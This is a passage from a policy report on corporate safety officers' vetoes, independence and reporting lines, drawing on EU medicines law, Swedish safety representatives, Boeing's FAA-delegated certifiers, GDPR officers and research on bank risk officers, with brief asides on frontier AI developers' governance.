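If the product is a batch of tablets in the EU and the head of safety is its certifier, the batch stays where it is until they sign, and they don't have to persuade anyone to hold it. The chief executive may reasonably ask whether the laboratory made a mistake, and if a technician used the wrong solution, a proper repeat of the test could clear the batch by Friday. The company could also ask regulators to approve a looser specification, but it is very unlikely to get an answer in two days. The batch's file would show the failed result, but the register would have no entry because it lists only certifications. If the chief executive found a second certifier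 to sign, the register would show who signed.

The American quality control unit can also block the release, if the head of safety belongs to it. The unit rejects the batch, and the company keeps records of the rejection and the investigation into the failure. The chief executive could dismiss the head of the unit, but the company would still have to reject the failed batch under a successor.

Under the Swedish rule, the chief executive almost certainly wins if the product endangers only customers, because the right to stop work protects people at the workplace. Being head of safety also doesn't by itself give someone that right.

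Suppose instead that the product is a packing machine, its emergency stop button has failed a test, and the company's own staff are due to run it on Friday. Their safety representative could order a stop on Wednesday morning. The chief executive would call the authority, and an inspector would normally arrive by Thursday. The inspector would decide the dispute, and may well do so before Friday. The representative's written reasons and the authority's decision would remain on record.

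Japan's written-opinion rule alone would let the chief executive overrule the officer, though other Japanese rules might still forbid the sale of a drug that didn't match its approved specification. The officer could deliver an opinion on Wednesday, the company could record its reasons for rejecting it on Thursday, and the launch could go ahead on Friday. If the product then hurt people, the file would show that the company knew about the failure. That may deter a chief executive who suspects that the officer is right, but it will do little to deter one who sincerely believes the failure is trivial and is happy to put that in writing.

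A QPPV in this position would also lose the argument inside the company, though they could send the result to the regulator.

### The case against vetoes

The most obvious drawback of a veto is delay. A hospital may be waiting for the rejected batch, and a company loses money every day it can't sell a finished product. The Swedish system limits the delay by bringing in an inspector within about a day and by letting the two sides settle without one. A regulator could not act as quickly if it had no inspector free that week or if its staff needed a month to understand the product. Disputes over vetoes of complicated products may therefore take a long time to resolve, even when the law provides for a quick review.

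A second worry is that officers will be too cautious, because they have a reason to refuse whenever they have doubts. If an officer approves a product that injures people, everyone can see who signed off on it. Blocking a harmless product deprives the people who would have benefited from it, but probably nobody will ever trace that loss back to the officer.

The Swedish figures are some evidence against this. Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report to the government on recruiting safety representatives, uses union figures to count about 96,000 representatives. There were 112 disputed stops in 2025, or roughly one for every 860 representatives, even though representatives are not liable for the damage a mistaken stop causes. They can also let work continue and ask the authority to rule on a problem the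 employer has failed to fix. They made 469 such requests in 2025, about four times the number of disputed stops.

Low use could also mean that representatives are afraid to use the power. In focus groups for the same report, union participants said one reason people don't volunteer for the role is that they fear falling out with managers and colleagues. Some thought that a reputation for being troublesome could put a representative's job at risk. Transport (2025), the Swedish transport workers' union, surveyed 1,187 of its safety representatives. Of the 683 who answered, 18% felt hindered in the role and another 15% sometimes did. Low use is therefore evidence against the concern that representatives will stop work constantly, but it can't show that they stop it as often as they should.

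Managers may also stop taking responsibility for safety. A production manager who knows someone else will check the batch has less reason to worry about a strange smell from the mixing tank. European medicines law leaves the company responsible even after a certifier has signed. A company could also require the production manager's signature, so that neither signer could say the decision was the other's. This would help somewhat, though each could still rely on the other's signature.

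Concealment is harder to deal with. The more power an officer has, the more managers gain by hiding bad news. An officer who can only advise is at worst a nuisance, but one who can block a launch gives managers a strong reason to conceal problems. They might delay a test until after the release, call a failure preliminary, or run informal trials first and send only the promising versions for official testing.

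The power to block is stronger when a release needs the officer's approval than when the officer has to step in to stop something. A Swedish representative has to learn about a danger before stopping it, so an employer can defeat the power by hiding the danger. A company that wants the batch certifier's signature has to produce the evidence, and the certifier can wait if a required test result is missing. The same approach would work for other products if the company had to list in advance which tests the officer must see, and the officer could check the original records as well as the summary. The American unit's authority to review production records is useful because it allows that kind of check.

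None of this stops outright forgery. A certifier who receives a convincing false result will sign, and the company and its customers may then trust the product more than they would have without the signature. Vetoes therefore need to be backed by inspectors who can check the paperwork against what happens in the factory.

On balance, these objections seem to be reasons to design a veto carefully more than reasons to reject one. A narrow trigger reduces overcaution, quick outside review reduces delay, and a rule against release when evidence is missing reduces concealment. An officer who could block any release, for any reason and for any length of time, would be open to all of the objections.

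### Why a fixed pass mark helps

A medicine's specification sets limits, such as how much active ingredient a tablet may contain. The regulator approves these limits when it licenses the medicine, before a given batch is made and before anyone knows whether rejecting it would badly hurt that quarter's sales. To decide whether the batch fails, the certifier only has to compare its test results with the limits.

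This makes the certifier much harder to argue with. If the limit is 95% of the stated dose and the tablets contain 91%, a chief executive can complain that the limit is silly but can't plausibly claim that the certifier is timid. Refusing also takes less courage, since any other certifier would have to do the same. If the dispute reaches an inspector, the inspector can settle it by checking the test result.

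*Annex 16* allows the certifier some judgement when something unexpected happens during manufacturing, but the product must meet its registered specifications. If a mixer runs slightly too long, for example, the certifier may consider certifying the batch after an assessment of the effects.

Without a fixed pass mark, an officer who thinks a product is too dangerous has only their own judgement to set against that of a chief executive who far outranks them. Ethics committees, which can refuse proposed research, face a similar problem because the risks they weigh can't be reduced to one number. The Swedish stop also rests on judgement, since "serious and immediate" has no fixed threshold, but Sweden makes up for this by having an outsider decide quickly. A veto based on judgement probably needs such a referee, while occasional inspections can be enough for one based on a fixed pass mark.

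Pass marks can be badly chosen, and whoever chooses them has much of the real power. A company that sets its own pass marks can set them where its products will pass, and if it can change them just before a launch, it can lift the veto without the officer's consent. A drug company needs the regulator's approval to change a registered specification, whereas frontier AI developers write the thresholds in their own safety frameworks and can revise them.

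Even with a good pass mark, companies can cheat by repeating a test until the product passes. American drug regulators object to this, which they call "testing into compliance." A failed result should stand unless an investigation finds a specific fault in the test, and the officer should see every attempt.

A more basic limitation is that a pass mark covers only dangers that somebody has anticipated. A batch of thalidomide could have met its manufacturing specification, because the harm came from the drug itself, which no batch test was designed to detect. This may explain why EU law gives a veto to the batch certifier, who checks a product against known limits, but only influence to the QPPV, who looks for harms that nobody has yet defined. A company whose products could be dangerous in both ways would need a veto for failed tests and, for dangers that no test had covered, a power to pause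 the release until an outsider could decide.

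## Independence from commercial pressure

An officer with the legal power to reject a product may still approve it because the manager who wants it approved also sets the officer's pay, or because the officer helped design it and wants it to sell. Lawmakers often respond by requiring the officer to be independent, which can mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of independence

1. No instructions. Managers may not tell the officer what to conclude.
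2. No conflicting duties. The officer has no second job, such as meeting a production target, that gives them a stake in the answer.
3. No interference. Nobody may threaten the officer, hurry them or otherwise lean on them while they decide.
4. No dismissal for doing the job. The company may not remove the officer for reaching a conclusion it dislikes.

A company can provide any of these without the rest. Suppose a toymaker forbids its managers to instruct the safety tester. The tester may still have designed the toy. If the company gives the design work to someone else, a sales manager can still press the tester to finish. If it bans sales staff from the laboratory, it can still lay the tester off. Germany's drug-safety officer is partly independent in this way, separate from the sales units but still replaceable.

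### Boeing's certifying employees

The United States lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the government's safety checking. Congress first permitted this in the 1920s. Since 2005, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been able to delegate the work to a whole company under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing received its first ODA in 2009. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that manufacturers routinely handle more than 90% of the certification work on large-aircraft projects this way.

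The company holds the authorization, and a defined group of its employees, called unit members, does the checking. Boeing has more than 1,000 of them, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the 2024 report of a panel that Congress ordered. Unit members approve designs, witness tests and inspect finished aircraft. While doing so, they act for the FAA and are "legally distinct from" Boeing, although Boeing still pays them.

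The FAA's rules also require the company to give unit members enough authority for their work and to ensure that no conflicting duties "or other interference" affect it. So on paper Boeing's certifying employees had the power to sign, freedom from the company's instructions, and a rule against interference, but neither FAA requirement mentioned dismissal.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and drew attention to how this worked in practice. BloombergQuint reported that investigators found Boeing had redesigned the system involved in both crashes in a way that made it much more dangerous, and that its own employees had then approved it.

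### What unit members reported

Before either 737 MAX crash, Boeing had evidence of pressure on its staff. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House of Representatives' investigation of the plane, published figures from an internal survey the company ran in November 2016. Later surveys included similar questions.

| Survey | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared retaliation for reporting it |
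|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2016 | 39% | 29% |
| Boeing, 2019 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| Integrity Lab, for Boeing, 2022 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The 2019 and 2022 surveys each went to about 1,000 unit members, with response rates of 60% and 71%. Even in 2022, when the result was much better, roughly 100 people who were certifying aircraft had experienced interference, or thought they had. Fear of retaliation fell much less than interference did, which may be because employees take longer to trust their managers than managers take to change their behaviour.

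The improvement is probably real, since about half of the 2022 respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem and only 5.6% thought it was getting worse. But its size is uncertain, because Boeing ran the earlier surveys itself, while an outside firm ran the 2022 one and worked out its questions with the FAA. As Aviation Week noted, Boeing also appeared to be sorting the answers by location and job, which might discourage a nervous employee at a small site from answering frankly.

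Between May and July 2021, the FAA interviewed 32 of about 1,400 Boeing employees involved in the programme, and 11 voiced concerns. According to CBS News, one had to explain to a manager why they couldn't approve something, and the company then looked for another employee who would. The interviews show that the pressure continued after the crashes, but 32 interviews can't establish how common it was, and the FAA wrote that the concerns needed further fact-finding.

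### The 2020 penalties and the law against interference

In August 2020, the FAA announced two proposed penalties, totalling $1.25 million, over the treatment of unit members at Boeing's South Carolina factory (FAA, 2020). According to HeraldNet, the agency alleged that managers had pressed staff to inspect an aircraft before it was ready, harassed inspectors to work faster and threatened to replace them. Sometimes managers waited outside an aircraft to time the inspection. A ban on instructions would not have stopped this, because a manager can do all of it without telling an inspector what to find.

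The FAA also alleged that after a manager in the unit complained of undue pressure, Boeing retaliated by not interviewing that person for a promotion. The agency dropped this allegation after investigating further, and took $33,333 off the penalty. Under the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), signed in February 2021, Boeing paid $1,217,854 for both cases. The FAA added $5.4 million because Boeing had missed targets in a 2015 agreement to improve its compliance, under which it had already paid $12 million (FAA, 2021).

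Congress passed a specific ban on interference in December 2020. The US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and a supervisor who does so personally faces a civil penalty. Interference includes the unit member having other duties that conflict with the work. It also includes "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats that a reasonable person would think were meant to influence the work.

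Much real pressure is neither blatant nor a conflicting duty. A manager might simply stop offering a stubborn engineer interesting projects. The FAA has tried to close this gap through policy. The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) counts reprisals as interference, including changes to a unit member's pay, duties, work location or employment because they reported a concern or considered doing so. It also requires:

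- an anonymous request to every unit member, each year, for reports of interference
- notice to the FAA within two business days of any allegation
- a company investigation within 30 days, whose result the FAA can reject
- a written promise by the company's senior managers to protect unit members from interference and reprisals.

The company may not stop a unit member from talking directly to the FAA for any purpose. Congress had already required this freedom in the same 2020 law. This freedom matters because the law otherwise directs unit members to report interference to an office of their own employer. The FAA intended to move the policy into its standing rules for the programme, and issued a new edition of those rules, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), in October 2025. A draft described in the Federal Register (2024) also covered FAA approval of the unit members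 some manufacturers choose, and FAA advisers for those members.

### What the expert panel found

By the time the panel reported in February 2024, Boeing had moved the unit's administration away from its design engineers and business divisions. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. It concluded that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still do so, particularly through pay and the rankings that help decide temporary layoffs.

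Some of the reorganisation was only on paper, as certain engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. A unit member's company supervisor, who had authority over their pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of their work for the FAA. Some unit members described changes in how their managers treated them, or new assignments they hadn't asked for. When the panel asked for figures on whether Boeing's protective measures were working, the company provided none.

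The panel's most surprising finding came from FAA staff, who described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a unit member and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. A unit member could therefore resist every pressure inside Boeing and still be overruled by the FAA's managers.

The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. Congress separately required yearly ethics training for ODA unit members, which the FAA's *N 8100.20* put into effect in 2026. Training may help unit members recognise improper pressure, but it doesn't change who sets their pay.

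### The 2025 penalty

FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one violation, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The FAA did not say whether the member signed off.

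Congress had banned interference by supervisors almost three years before this happened, and the FAA's policy against reprisals was in force. Only part of the total fine was for pressing the unit member. The rest covered hundreds of faults in quality control, some connected with the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reported that Boeing paid in full in January 2026, which neither Boeing nor the FAA disclosed until September. Senator Richard Blumenthal had called such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business". The FAA had predicted in 2021 that the new law would allow bigger penalties for undue pressure, but $3.1 million was the most it could lawfully impose for all the violations it found.

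### Why the power to sign wasn't enough

The power to withhold a signature was real, since nobody would have pressured the unit member in the 2025 case if Boeing could have delivered the aircraft without it. But that power also gives others a reason to pressure whoever holds it, and Boeing's employees had too little protection for a job in which a refusal could delay a delivery.

The easiest way for a manager to get around a refusal was probably to replace the person who refused. The unit had more than 1,000 members, so a manager could hope to find someone more obliging, and the interviewee in 2021 said the company had tried to do this. The European batch certifier could be replaced in the same way. This tactic would be much harder to use if a refusal stayed attached to the aircraft and a second signer had to see and answer it.

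An employee who refused could also suffer for it long after the decision. Someone who delays a delivery in March may get a poor pay rise in December or a bad place in the next furlough ranking, without anyone mentioning the delay. The dropped allegation about the promotion may show how hard such a reprisal is to prove, even for a federal agency with investigative powers, or it may mean that no reprisal took place.

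Better protection would not have solved every problem, because independence helps only an officer who knows that something is wrong. An engineer who has misunderstood a design may approve it without any pressure. The findings about the redesigned 737 MAX system do not by themselves show whether the people who approved it were afraid or mistaken.

### The protected officer without a veto

European privacy law does the opposite, giving an officer strong protection but little power. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation and monitors whether it obeys the law, but cannot forbid it to use anyone's data.

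Article 38 of the GDPR directly addresses most of the four meanings. The organisation must ensure that the officer receives no instructions about how to carry out their tasks, and it may not dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. The officer may have other duties only if these create no conflict of interests. The article contains no general ban on interference, but in guidance adopted in 2017, European privacy regulators interpreted "penalise" broadly enough to include delaying a promotion or even threatening to do so.

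The rule on conflicting duties can apply to people with no role in sales. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined a telecoms company, widely identified as Proximus, €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. All three are checking functions, but the head of a department decides how it uses personal data, so the officer would have been supervising their own decisions.

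The EU's Court of Justice adopted a similar test in *X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21) in February 2023. A semiconductor company's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The court held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other role involves determining the purposes and means of processing personal data, and left the German courts to apply this to the facts. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that June that the two posts were typically incompatible.

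Germany gives data protection officers more protection from dismissal than the GDPR does. Where the law obliges a company to have an officer, the company can end the officer's employment only for "just cause", which normally means serious misconduct or something comparable. The protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post. In *Leistritz* (C-534/20), decided in June 2022, a company had dismissed its officer because it was reorganising and wanted to outsource the work. The dismissal had nothing to do with the officer's conclusions, so the GDPR's own ban didn't apply. The Court of Justice held that Germany could still protect the officer, as long as the rule didn't keep someone in the post who lacked the necessary qualities or failed to do the job.

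The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a survey of data protection officers in January 2024. Twenty-five authorities collected more than 17,000 responses from officers and their organisations. Most officers said they had the skills they needed, clearly defined tasks and freedom from instructions. But the Board also found that some had too few resources, some held other roles that put their independence in doubt, and some did not report to top management.

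This is more encouraging than the Boeing surveys, but the two are hard to compare. The privacy regulators asked about compliance with a law they enforce, which gave organisations a reason to describe themselves favourably. A company also has less need to instruct an officer whose advice it can reject.

### Who has to agree to a dismissal

A ban on dismissing officers for doing their job only protects an officer who can prove the employer's motive, and a careful employer will offer another reason, such as a reorganisation. Whistleblower laws, including those that now cover some AI staff, often have the same problem. Germany's requirement of just cause avoids much of it by making the employer show a good reason for the dismissal.

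Under Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without the prior approval of the management body "in its supervisory function", meaning the directors in their role of overseeing the executives. A chief executive who is tired of hearing that the bank's property loans are too risky would have to persuade those directors to remove the head of risk.

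Article 41 of the Digital Services Act has a similar rule for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager, in a function separate from the company's operations, and the company may not remove them without the prior approval of the management body. The Act does not reserve that approval for the body's supervisory function, so if executives sit on the body, they may help approve the removal of an officer they want gone.

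Neither rule limits the reasons for a dismissal, so directors who share the chief executive's impatience can approve one on purely commercial grounds. How much protection the officer gains depends on how independent the directors are and whether they hear from the officer before the vote.

The bank rule has better timing because the officer stays in post while the directors decide whether to approve the dismissal. A German labour court can declare a dismissal void, but its judgment may come years later, and a replacement could approve a disputed product the day after the officer leaves. The two protections would work well together, since a court could still check the reasons after the board had agreed. Neither would stop a company from keeping the officer but cutting their bonus, so the FAA's inclusion of pay and duties is a useful addition.

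### Isolation and entrenchment

Protecting officers can isolate them from the people they check. The FAA panel found that some Boeing staff, both inside and outside the unit, hesitated to work together on compliance questions. Some saw heated discussions as interference. The panel thought the lack of open exchange during design might be hampering the engineering. An engineer who can ask a certifier about a doubtful part during design may avoid a failed inspection later.

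Some of the isolation had other causes. Unit members away from Boeing's main sites in Washington State felt less supported, which the panel linked to physical distance, and many experienced staff had left during the pandemic. FAA employees had also asked unit members for information beyond their delegated work, such as how Boeing managed its suppliers, and colleagues may well be guarded around someone they suspect of informing on them. The panel proposed stopping these extra requests and making clear that unit members could mentor engineers and help them prepare their evidence without anyone treating it as interference. Both changes seem better than weakening the protection, since the isolation here comes mostly from uncertainty about what the rules allow.

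Entrenchment is harder to avoid. An officer who can't be removed may become lazy or block things out of habit. A company that can't easily dismiss its officer also has more reason to appoint a timid one. The Court of Justice's condition in *Leistritz* in principle allows an incompetent officer to be removed, but someone still has to prove the incompetence, and a company that disagrees with its officer will often sincerely believe the officer is bad at the job.

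*X-FAB Dresden* shows how slow this can be even when the employer has a good case. The company first removed its officer in December 2017, at the request of the state's data protection authority, and the dispute lasted until the Federal Labour Court ruled in June 2023. Because the regulator already supported the removal, a rule that required its consent, rather than a court's later finding of just cause, might have settled the matter in 2017.

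## Reporting lines and access to the board

Directors can't act on a warning they never receive, and they can't fairly judge a dispute if they have heard only the chief executive's side. Whether they hear from the safety officer depends on the officer's reporting line. Companies use this phrase for three relationships:

- The management line runs to whoever assigns the officer's daily work and decides how many staff they get.
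- The findings line runs to whoever receives the officer's conclusions.
- The pay line runs to whoever sets the officer's salary and bonus and can remove them.

One boss may manage a safety or risk officer day to day, set the officer's pay, and control the officer's appointment and removal, but these powers can also be split. The organisation chart that a European drug company must produce shows the QPPV's position, but doesn't have to show who decides the QPPV's bonus. Under Swiss banking rules, set out in KPMG's *FINMA Circular 2017/01*, the board appoints and removes the chief risk officer, regardless of who manages the officer day to day. This goes a little further than the EU rule that directors must approve a removal.

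### How a finding gets softer

Suppose a tester at a frontier AI developer reports to the head of testing, who reports to the head of research, who reports to the chief executive, who reports to the board. The tester finds that a new model gave useful help with a dangerous biology task in 6 of 40 attempts, and recommends delaying the release.

1. The head of testing knows that 40 attempts is a small sample, and writes that the model "sometimes" helped and that more testing would be useful.
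2. The head of research has a dozen test results to summarise and gives this one a single line: some biological risk remains, and a fix is under way.
3. The chief executive tells the board that the main safety tests are finished and that staff are working through the remaining issues.

The number and the recommendation disappeared at the first step, and by the last step the directors had no reason to ask about either. Nobody lied, and everyone had a sensible reason to shorten the message.

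Having the head of testing write directly to the board would eliminate two of the three rewrites, but the remaining one might get worse. A head of testing whose bonus depends on the head of research and on launching by a certain date has a reason to write mildly, whoever the reader is. Direct reporting therefore works better if the board also controls the head of testing's pay and receives the tester's original figures with the summary.

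### Banks whose risk officers reported to the board

Researchers have studied reporting lines most closely in banks, because the crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested hundreds of them at once. A bank's chief risk officer oversees all its risks, from bad loans to trading losses. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) reports that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk instead of a chief risk officer. The head of risk usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy.

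Aebi and colleagues studied how 372 American banks were governed in 2006 and how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. They could establish reporting lines for only 85 banks, mostly large ones. Seven had a chief risk officer who reported directly to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The table compares each group with the remaining banks, after adjusting for factors such as size, capital and board make-up.

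| Chief risk officer reports to | Banks | Share return during the crisis | Return on equity, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 7 | 24 points higher | 10 points higher |
| Chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower | 17 points lower |

The average share in this sample lost 26% of its value, so these differences are very large and probably overstate the effect of reporting lines. Changing who the chief risk officer reports to seems unlikely, by itself, to save a bank a quarter of its share price. With seven banks in one group and six in the other, a couple of unusual banks could account for much of the gap. The pattern held when the researchers lengthened the crisis period and when they measured performance in other ways. But the comparison group is mixed, since about 20 of the other banks had a chief risk officer on the executive board who reported to neither the board of directors nor the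 chief executive.

Putting the risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to share returns. Having a board risk committee was associated with lower returns unless the committee met often. In the main estimates, the disadvantage disappeared at six or seven meetings a year, but the average committee met about four times.

### The risk officer's standing

Share returns show what happened to a bank's owners, which is only loosely related to how safely it was run. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used a measure closer to safety. Their "tail risk" is a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. They studied 72 large American banking groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and scored each group's risk management every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six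 facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Banks that scored one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference, had about 5% lower tail risk the following year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with its own record in other years, the difference was 13%. The average loss on a very bad day was 4.7%, so a 13% reduction would make it about 4.1%. During the crisis, banks that had scored well beforehand had fewer bad loans, higher profits and about 11% lower tail risk, though the researchers urged caution about the size of these effects.

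The score leaves out the reporting line, so it can't confirm what Aebi and colleagues found. It is evidence that a risk officer's general standing matters, together with an active and informed board committee. Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to separate the officer's role from the committee's. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with the quality of the committee, and higher profits mainly with the officer's relative pay. But when they compared each bank with its own past, neither alone had a detectable relationship with tail risk. These results therefore give a bank little guidance on which of the six things to change first.

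### Careful banks may do both

The main weakness of both studies is that a cautious bank is likely to both empower its risk officer and make safer loans. The officer's power could then reflect the bank's caution and have no effect on losses. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no statistical way to rule this out.

Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that it happens. Banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years, and they did not strengthen it any faster. A bank that had learned from its losses should have built stronger risk management. Some banks seem to have liked risk and had little interest in officers who might restrain it.

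Comparing a bank with its own past rules out differences in caution that never change, but a bank might become more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for a reason to strengthen risk management other than the bank's own change in caution. They used how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. The part of a bank's score predicted from its peers' changes was still associated with lower tail risk. This helps, but banks of similar size may also share regulators and lines of business, which could affect their risk in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in caution could not explain the whole result, and thought that greater caution and stronger risk management probably both contributed.

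The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows a better test because it forced banks to act regardless of their culture. It required American banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich compared banks that had to add one or the other with banks that already complied, before and after the change. They also compared banks above the $10 billion threshold with smaller ones that had no committee. Their summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), covers 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the rest.

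This is stronger causal evidence than the crisis studies provide, and it is discouraging if the hope is that a law creating a safety post will make companies safer. The researchers suggested that some banks might treat the requirement as a nuisance or appoint people who can't spot serious problems, while others might take more risk because they now trusted their controls. They tested whether having the posts mattered but did not compare reporting lines, so a direct line to the board could still help an officer whom the bank takes seriously.

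Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin are more pessimistic in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). They argue that chief risk officers encouraged banks to buy the new, untested derivatives whose use soared before the crisis. Their sample was the 157 largest American banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). Pernell explained in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers had stopped trying to minimise risk and instead used derivatives to raise it to the allowed limit. Other managers may also have become less careful once someone else was in charge of risk.

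Pernell and colleagues' conclusion conflicts with Ellul and Yerramilli's, though the two studies measured different things. A bank could count as having a risk officer in Pernell's study while paying that person little and leaving the risk committee inactive. Still, even with a better reporting line, an officer who has adopted the company's commercial goals will have fewer warnings to send.

### Keeping lawyers and finance chiefs out of the line

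American hospitals and other healthcare companies employ compliance officers to check that they follow federal rules, including those on billing government health programmes. In November 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published the voluntary *General Compliance Program Guidance*, which covers whom these officers should report to. Under the guidance, as reproduced by Corporate Compliance Insights, the officer should neither run the legal and finance departments nor answer to them. The officer also shouldn't advise the company on law or finance, or manage people who do.

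According to Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), the inspector general has long held that the compliance officer should report to the chief executive or the board. Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) adds that an officer who reports to the chief executive should also have direct and independent access to the board, and enough stature to deal with other senior leaders as an equal. The inspector general previously imposed such terms mostly through corporate integrity agreements with companies that had broken the rules, but now recommends them to everyone.

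The guidance's general reason is that compliance officers should be free of other duties that might impair their ability to identify and raise risks. The duties of lawyers and finance chiefs could do this. Suppose a compliance officer discovers that a hospital has charged the government for thousands of unnecessary scans. The head of legal may have to defend the hospital against an investigation and would probably prefer that the officer not describe the discovery in an email. The finance chief would have to find the money for a repayment. Either might have a sound professional reason to ask the officer to wait or to describe the problem less bluntly, and an officer who reports to them will find it hard to refuse.

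The same reasoning applies to other jobs. According to Crowell & Moring's *OIG Issues Updated General Compliance Program Guidance*, the compliance officer should not be responsible for billing or involved in contracting. Despite the advice on lawyers, legal counsel oversees the compliance officer in 15% of organisations, according to Kusserow (2023) in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*.

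The inspector general's advice is based on experience with companies that broke the rules, not on a comparison of outcomes under different reporting lines. It also allows the officer to report to either the chief executive or the board, whereas Aebi and colleagues found opposite results for banks with those two arrangements. The advice and the study can be reconciled if reporting to the chief executive is safe only when the officer can also go to the board without the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues did not record whether the six officers who reported to chief executives could do that.

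### Staying close to the chief executive

The usual argument for having the officer report to the chief executive is that the officer learns more, and sooner. An officer who attends the chief executive's weekly meeting may hear about a product months before it appears in a board paper, when it is still easier to change. Directors are mostly part-time and know little about the company beyond what its staff tell them. Colleagues may also become guarded around an officer who regularly bypasses the chief executive, as some of Boeing's staff did around its certifying employees.

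Ellul and Yerramilli's results give this some support, since their score is higher when the risk officer holds executive rank and earns nearly as much as the chief executive. The six banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive are evidence against it, though six is far too few to settle the question. Those banks did worse than the others, even if their officers had better information. Aebi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of aims, because a chief executive who wants growth may give little weight to an officer who wants limits.

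This is a good argument for keeping the officer in the chief executive's meetings, but it doesn't require the chief executive to control the officer's findings or pay. Aebi and colleagues recommended putting the officer and the chief executive at the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board, and warned that this might reduce a bank's performance in ordinary years. An officer outside the chief executive's circle can use formal rights to get some of the information they would otherwise miss. Crowell & Moring list the authority to review any relevant document and, in an investigation, to interview anyone connected with the organisation. These rights help less when the officer doesn't yet know there is anything to ask about.

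The value of a direct line to the board also depends on the board. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, report that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the financial crisis. In the American sample, however, banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspected that directors had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. In 2006, such a board might have been less receptive to an officer's warning about mortgages than the chief executive would have been. JPMorgan had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out.

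Boards are also slow. A committee that meets four times a year can review a bank's lending policy, but it is little use to an officer who finds a fault 48 hours before a launch. The safety committees on some AI companies' boards could have the same problem. The officer would need to be able to call the committee's chair without asking the chief executive first, and the launch would have to wait until the chair replied.

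## Personal liability of safety officers

An officer who can report directly to the board still has to decide to do so, and keeping quiet is usually easier. Personal liability gives officers a selfish reason to speak up, because they could lose money, their career or even their freedom by staying silent.

The law can hold an officer liable for their own failures, such as ignoring reports of liver damage or sending regulators a false figure. It can also hold the officer liable for the company's failures, such as selling a drug after the officer warned against it. Punishing the officer for the company's decision makes little sense unless the officer could have stopped it.

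### Fines and prison terms in medicines law

In the UK, many breaches of the safety-monitoring rules carry up to two years in prison under *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, though failing to have a QPPV carries only a fine. Most of the requirements apply to the company that holds the licence, so if a QPPV runs the monitoring system badly, the company is normally the one in breach. The QPPV's clearest personal risk is probably the offence of giving regulators false or misleading information under a safety-monitoring duty, because it applies to any person who provides the information and the QPPV is the regulators' contact point.

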